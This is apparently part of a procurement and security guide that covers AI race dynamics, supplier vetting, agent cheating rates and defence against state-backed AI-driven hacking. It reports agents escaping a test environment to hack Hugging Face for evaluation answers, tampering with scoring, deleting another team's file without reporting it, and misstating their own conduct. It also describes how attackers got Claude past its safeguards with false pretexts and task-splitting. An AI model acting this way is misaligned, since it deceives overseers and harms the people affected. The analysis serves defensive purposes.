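Developer C is American, but its coding assistant could still be built on a Chinese model, as Composer 2 from the American company Cursor is. The company should ask Developer C in writing which base model the assistant uses and whether it will give notice before changing it. If Developer C refuses to answer, the company cannot honestly tell customers that it uses no Chinese AI, and it should choose another tool for any contract that requires that promise.

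## Vetting a supplier that is under pressure from rivals and governments

A developer that openly names its base model may still have rushed its safety tests. Developers decide how long to test while rivals prepare competing models and governments press them to speed up, hold back or change their terms. Customers see very little of this, so they need some idea of how competition affects safety to judge a supplier's answers.

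### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to argue that competition makes AI less safe. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.

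The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. Hostility between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when:

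se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and full hostility, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
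|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk always rises with hostility until it reaches its maximum, and is always lowest when the teams are ignorant. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by hostility, so a team with a big lead can be careful.

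Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. Extra teams then lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that does not need to take risks. With μ = 6 and hostility of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, precautions always slow development, and developers have no customers. Real developers sell competing products year after year, and a customer who gets an insecure one can leave. Armstrong and colleagues also considered a disaster caused by the first very powerful AI, whereas most companies buying a coding assistant worry about smaller failures.

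### How competition can reward safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can also compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

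Legal liability is easy to add to the race model. Suppose the winner has to pay damages after a disaster that are as large as the prize, so that it gets −1 instead of 0. With five fully hostile teams, μ = 1 and no information, the balance becomes:

s − (1 − s) = 2/5, so s = 0.7

The risk of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. Real liability is usually much weaker, because suppliers' standard contracts cap damages, often at roughly what the customer paid in a year. A supplier's reputation suffers only from failures that somebody notices. A customer that asks for test results before buying gives the developer a reason to do well on the tests.

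### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The most direct evidence of race pressure comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company's old safety policy set required safeguards for each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*) reports its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

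This closely resembles the reasoning in the race model. A company that sells itself on safety had little to gain from admitting that its rivals had influenced it, although blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's promises are worth anything. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, so a customer that relied on the January version should have kept a copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

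Other developers had moved in a similar direction a year earlier. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

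OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain as racing. In July a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding how fast it developed models. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and says this hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

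A company that cared only about finishing first would not have done this. But the break-in was public and embarrassing, so OpenAI's response is better evidence that visible failures change behaviour than that developers are careful without public scrutiny. The response also came during a dispute about the company's safety staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

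### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

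| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The OpenAI and Gemini 4 results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rest are in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

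Cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly 80 among developers in the same race, and Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so racing alone doesn't explain cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates while competing fiercely with each other, which fits Amodei's argument better than the pessimistic one. However, the figures come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether Claude would have cheated less if Anthropic had spent another two months on it.

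The averages also don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude's result. A company could use that model without trouble unless its own work resembled the one bad scenario, in which case the cheating would do serious harm. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but also stops customers from checking how relevant the tests are to their work.

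In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the cheating to training and alignment techniques, according to CyberScoop. Fewer than half of the models said the rule-breaking was wrong when a user challenged them, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check.

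### Telling race pressure from other causes

A developer might ship a less safe model because a rival was about to release its own model, because it made a technical mistake, because it wanted to save money, or because it sincerely changed its mind about a risk. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Tests get shorter when a rival is about to release, and longer again under a rule that binds everyone | Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause, and the 2025 report about OpenAI's testers |
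| Training methods | Models from one developer differ widely | Google's range of results, and AISI's explanation |
| Saving money | Safety staff and computing power shrink even when no rival is close | Disputed for OpenAI, whose new monitoring costs more |
| New judgement of the risk | The developer publishes the evidence that changed its mind | Anthropic said the industry had reached no consensus on risks, which is an absence of evidence |

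The best test would compare how many days each developer spent testing each model with the dates of rivals' releases, but developers don't routinely publish their testing times. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated 10 to 18 November 2026. They could be that close together because the companies timed their releases around each other's, or because both wanted to release something before the end of the year.

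On this evidence, race pressure has weakened some written promises, and Anthropic admits this. The evidence that it makes products less safe is much weaker. A customer should worry most about cuts to safety measures that take time and that outsiders cannot see, because a developer in a hurry can make those cuts without losing sales.

### The dispute over slowing development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants developers to slow down together. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI is increasingly building its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents like those that hacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposes a three-step plan but does not want to halt training.

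1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading developer, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

As part of his slowdown plan, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). According to Rhodium Group's summary of the reasoning, the United States can accept limits on how fast it develops AI only if China slows down too.

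The race model partly supports this argument, because a leader with a bigger lead can choose more safety, and chip controls are meant to widen the lead. But the lead that matters is over the second-placed team, and an American developer's closest rival is currently another American developer. Slowing China doesn't widen that lead or reduce the pressure from that rival unless the American developers also restrain each other, so the third step depends heavily on the second.

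Controls could also make the two countries more hostile. For example, if a leader has a lead of 0.4 and hostility is 0.5, its safety is 0.8. If controls raise the lead to 0.5 but also raise hostility to 1, safety falls to 0.5. Beijing's reaction suggests the risk is real. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and the commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

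**Some critics think the plan is self-serving.** Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests it already runs. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because they would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them do. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, have power only because governments require banks to admit them.

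Karpf's point about evaluators is convincing, and a customer should remember it when a supplier mentions outside testing. The point about motive is less conclusive, since a proposal can help Anthropic and still be right. Whatever the motive, fixed testing costs would burden small developers more than large ones, and restrictions on China would weaken the main source of open-weight models. Customers might then get models that are tested more carefully, but from fewer suppliers.

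Others attack the plan from the opposite direction. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that any American slowdown would help Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in one model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei needs to answer that question to support his case for tight controls.

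President Trump rejected calls for regulation. On 29 September he signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". A customer can still ask a signatory for the audit it promised.

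### The antitrust suit

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape a dangerous race by agreeing to be safer, but American competition law may forbid such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

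The plaintiffs say that the four companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three companies' leaders publicly endorsed it. They argue that a slower pace makes a subscription worth less. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to a "shortcut" in which rivals replace individual accountability with collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit also cites a July statement by senior employees at several developers about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

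American law requires an actual agreement, and companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. Four executives who publicly praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show harm, since OpenAI and Google had released new models by mid-November. But Amodei himself saw the legal problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations between developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

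Even a weak antitrust suit may make company lawyers nervous about shared safety standards. Customers don't have that problem when they ask their own suppliers for test results, because they are only negotiating a purchase. If enough customers separately make the same request, developers have a reason to meet it without talking to each other.

### What a dominant supplier can impose

In the race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, but a customer with fewer suppliers to choose from has less power over each of them. Suppose the payments company from the earlier examples pays Developer A $300,000 a year, an amount Developer A would hardly notice losing. The company would need three months to replace the model in its customer-service assistant. Both sides therefore know that Developer A can refuse almost any request.

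A small customer that objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 could only accept it or use another model.

Suppliers also decide when to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them complained. A single business customer that had carefully tuned its instructions for GPT-4o would not have brought it back.

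A supplier may compete with its own customers. Anysphere sells access to Anthropic's Claude models in its coding tool Cursor, which competes with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Anthropic sets the price of one of its competitor's main inputs and can see how much the competitor buys. It can also add new features to its own tool first.

**The best model may not be for sale.** OpenAI was already assessing Astra in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called it the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. Holding such a model back for safety tests is sensible, but if the developer's own engineers use it in the meantime, the developer gets a head start over customers who sell competing software. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer is holding a model back for safety or for commercial advantage.

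A customer's bargaining power comes mainly from being able to switch suppliers. The payments company has tested a substitute for its dispute summaries, which gives it more influence over Developer B than skilled negotiation would. It has less bargaining power over its customer-service assistant, because it hasn't tested the substitute. The law also helps, because a supplier that wants to sell to European financial firms has to accept the exit and transition terms that DORA requires. A smaller supplier with a slightly weaker model may agree to much better terms.

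### Questions for a supplier

A company should question a supplier before signing or renewing a contract, while the supplier still wants its business. It should ask about the exact version of the product it will use and attach the answers to the contract, so that it has recourse if any are false.

| Question | Document that answers it | The answer is worthless if |
|---|---|---|
| How long did you test this version, and who could have delayed its release? | The model's published safety report, with dates and the name of the responsible person or committee | It covers an earlier version or only says that testing was "rigorous" |
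| Who tested it from outside, what could they see, and who paid them? | The tester's own full report | The tester needed the supplier's permission to publish, or the supplier supplies only quotations |
| How often does it cheat or exceed its permissions on work like ours? | Results for each scenario | It gives one average, or the model's own account of its behaviour |
| Which safety promises can you drop without telling us? | The dated policy, its list of changes, and a notice clause | The promises are on a website that the contract does not mention |
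| What do you keep from our requests, and which governments can demand it? | The data agreement, the list of subcontractors, and a count of past government demands | It says only that the supplier "complies with applicable law" |
| How long will this version remain available? | A retirement date in the contract, with a remedy | The supplier can change the date whenever it likes |
| Do you compete with us, and which of your teams can see our data? | A ban on using our data to develop products, and an audit of staff access | It rules out training on our data but not product research |
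| Do your own product teams use a stronger model than we can buy? | A written policy on internal use and release | It talks only about safety and avoids the commercial question |

Large suppliers will answer some of these questions with a link to a public page, which is fine if the page names the version and gives dates. A refusal is also informative, but a developer may have a good security reason to keep some test details private, so the company should check what other suppliers disclose before treating a refusal as a bad sign.

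Suppose Developer A tells the payments company that independent experts tested its agent extensively. The company asks for the report and finds that it covers the previous version. The company should treat the current version's safety as an open question and run its own test. For example, it could ask the agent to clear space on a test server and see whether it cheats by deleting another team's files, which are the easiest to delete. An agent that cheats in 8% of runs has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts. One that cheats in 0.8% of runs has only a 33% chance, so 50 clean runs would not prove much about an agent that rarely cheats.

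If Developer A still won't say how long it tested the new version, the company can take two precautions without the supplier's consent. It can stay on the old version for a few weeks while other customers find the faults, and it can require a person's approval before the agent deletes files or sends payments.

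## Defending against state-backed attackers with unequal access to AI

The AI agents that companies use for work can also break into other companies' networks. Government hackers already use such agents, and a few developers decide which defenders can use the best ones. Most companies therefore have to plan for attackers whose tools may be better than their own.

### Whom states attack, and why

According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile governments much, although it makes their hackers faster and lets them attack more targets. If so, older cases are still a good guide to who is at risk.

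Trade secrets attract governments that want to catch up in an industry. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. His job gave him access to the files, so a better firewall would not have stopped him.

**Model weights** are a target because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can then remove its safeguards. Developers and the cloud providers that host their models are the most exposed. A bank that has trained an open-weight model on its own fraud cases is less exposed, but a thief could still test fake payments on a stolen copy until one passed.

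Governments use customer data to track people. By 2024, the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies and taken call records. Payment, travel and health companies hold data that is just as useful for tracking people.

Access to critical infrastructure may be of no use to an attacker until a crisis. In February 2024 American agencies reported that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept its access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them later. A hacker who only waits does very little that the victim could notice. AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure could come within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

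A small company can also become a target because of whom it serves. The payments company from the earlier examples has data on what millions of people buy and is directly connected to several banks.

### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state-backed attack by AI agents. The operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into "a handful" of them.

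The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the first break-in and the final theft. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools.

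Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, but does not explain how it measured this. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, so the operator accounted for about 5% of the time. The estimate is probably best read as meaning that AI did most of the work.

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the attack, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but published no basis for this. Investigators usually attribute an attack by looking at the attackers' working hours and language, whether a known group has used the same servers and tools before, and whether the targets would especially interest one government. The tools in this attack didn't help identify the group because anyone can download them. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and requests, but outsiders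 can't check them.

Security researchers complained at the time that Anthropic had released no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other companies could search for in their logs. Some also doubted that the AI had worked so independently. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated.

Anthropic had something to gain from the report, which recommends AI for defence, because it sells AI. But it admitted that its own product had done the hacking, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. The missing evidence weakens the attribution more than the description of the method, and a company can defend against the method without knowing which government was behind the attack.

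### Other attacks

Russia's hackers seem to have used AI too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which used Alibaba's Qwen model to generate commands for infected computers. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions another campaign, in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This evidence is thin, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services.

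Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers combine ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC did not attribute the rise to states, and none of the weaknesses involved was new.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that they did not yet see exploitation rising in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both observations can be true if attackers are switching to AI faster than the total number of attacks is growing. Spies and criminals can use the same frameworks, so a company will often be unable to tell which is attacking it during the first hours.

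### Who gets the best models for defence

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on general sale. The named launch partners were all American and included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to the model.

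OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Both programmes helped companies, foundations and governments find and fix flaws before open models could find them, and both developers later sold their programmes as products, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, whereas Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily. Selected security partners already had access during the two-week delay, according to Axios.

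Early access to a model can be very valuable. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 that it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering out their false alarms. Companies can copy those techniques without joining an access programme.

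A government can also end up choosing a developer's partners, as happened in June, when the trusted partners that regained access to Mythos 5 were American companies and agencies.

Governments elsewhere responded mainly with tests and warnings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking and defence within months. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's banking system for the G20, and China's top intelligence official voiced similar concerns, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

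A European bank outside these programmes still benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes software it uses, but nobody in Glasswing is looking for flaws in the payment system the bank's own staff wrote in 2009.

### The argument over restricted release

Supporters of restriction want software makers to fix the most important flaws before attackers can find them, and Mozilla's results show that this can work. The danger is also real, since Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. The developer can still withdraw a restricted model if something goes wrong.

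One objection is that the advantage doesn't last. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in AISI's tests. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have made it impossible to limit these abilities to trusted users.

Restrictions can also hinder honest users more than attackers. On 8 December Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, so a company that wants to test its own encryption needs another tool. An attacker can download GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

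Patches create a third problem, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight working exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows. Every patch from Glasswing therefore protects the companies that install it quickly but gives attackers a hint about how to attack the others.

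Restricted release makes most sense for the first few months and for software that nearly everyone uses. It helps excluded companies with a lot of their own code much less, and it leaves companies that patch slowly worse off than before. Developers could reduce the harm by granting access based on what recipients protect, regardless of nationality, and by sharing their search methods, as Mozilla has done.

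### What AISI's tests found

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), except for the last two rows, which come from AISI's later tests.

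| Model | Access | Zero Energy solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Never | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | Never | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Never | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

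Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds under these test conditions. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with people watching its network should do better than the undefended test network did.

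The price of each attempt may matter more to an ordinary company than the success rate. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try a hundred companies for $16,800, so a small supplier can no longer assume that it isn't worth a skilled hacker's time.

### From the open-weight lag to a deadline

If attackers will soon be able to download models as capable as today's restricted ones, a company can use the restricted models' release dates to work out when it must finish its repairs. To do this, it needs to estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking.

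Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cyber benchmarks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The range is wide partly because results varied by test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

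AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is consistent with one later release. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, so the estimate implied an open-weight equivalent between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on one small simulated network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is much too small to show which model is better. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

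The planning rule is then:

deadline for repairs = date the ability first appears in a closed model + lag

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, but GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra already shared first place on Epoch AI's general index on 23 October. The safer calculation therefore starts no later than 23 October.

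| Assumed lag | Basis | Counting from 23 October | Counting from mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI's shortest estimate | Late February 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |
| 6 months | Epoch AI's shorter estimate | Late April 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
| 7 months | The longer estimate from both | Late May 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 10 months | The slowest case from 2025 | Late August 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

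The NCSC also expects that open-weight models will probably have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. A sensible plan would be to finish the most urgent repairs by the end of February and the rest by the end of May.

These dates could be wrong in either direction. Developers might withhold their models' weights or weaken the models. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on one test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the model still matched Mythos 5, and someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in. A jump as large as Astra's might also take longer to copy than earlier ones.

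State-backed hackers may not have to wait for such abilities to become widespread. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed American model, and a government may have access to unreleased models. The deadline is therefore an estimate of when nearly everyone, including criminals, will have these abilities. A company that a state has particular reason to attack should act as though it has already passed.

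The company should also recalculate its deadline whenever a closed model passes a test that earlier ones failed, because the best models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, by the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed models 6.5 months from now, the best closed models will handle tasks 2^(6.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.6 times as long.

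**Half a year is a reasonable deadline for redesigning a network, but far too long for installing a published patch.** In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A user who clicked on a malicious link could have lost control of the browser before any update was available.

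### What to do first

A company without privileged access to AI should start by removing the weaknesses that attackers reach first and that are easy to fix. The NCSC's main advice after the Zero Energy result was to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

1. **Remove what doesn't need to face the internet.** Scan the company's addresses from outside, find an owner for each system and switch off any that nobody claims. Do this in the first week.
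2. **Fix the logins.** Use passkeys for administrators and remote access, and cancel any password or access key that has appeared in code or a leak. When AI models reached real companies' systems during tests last summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.
3. **Patch in hours.** Turn on automatic updates for browsers and laptops. For servers, try an update on a few machines first, because a faulty one can also stop the business. Agree in advance who may take a service offline when a flaw is public and no patch exists.
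4. **Limit what one stolen account can reach**, by the end of February. The payments company's merchant-sorting server, for instance, needs no connection to the system that approves payments. Delete customer data that the company no longer needs, since nobody can steal it afterwards.
5. **Set traps and have someone ready to respond.** Claude systematically tried the credentials it found in 2025, so a fake administrator password that no employee would use can reveal a similar agent. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run could start at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and finish before 4:30 a.m. A small company can pay a monitoring service to watch at night. It should also sign a contract with an incident response firm before it needs one, because a wave of serious flaws in October left responders strained, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.
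6. **Search the company's own code**, by the end of May. Start with programs that handle money, passwords or customer data. The company can register for the developers' verified-access schemes, but should begin with a model it can already use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Fix each batch of flaws before looking for more, since a list of 300 unrepaired weaknesses is itself worth stealing.

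The order of priorities changes for some targets. A chip designer worried about an insider like Linwei Ding should rank limits on staff downloads near the top, while a water company should first make sure it can run its pumps by hand.

### How to tell whether it is working

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of security because it rises when a company searches harder. Firefox's count rose from 22 bugs to 271, but the browser did not become twelve times less secure. The measures below track how exposed the company is and how quickly it reacts. The goals are judgements for a medium-sized company, and no regulator requires them.

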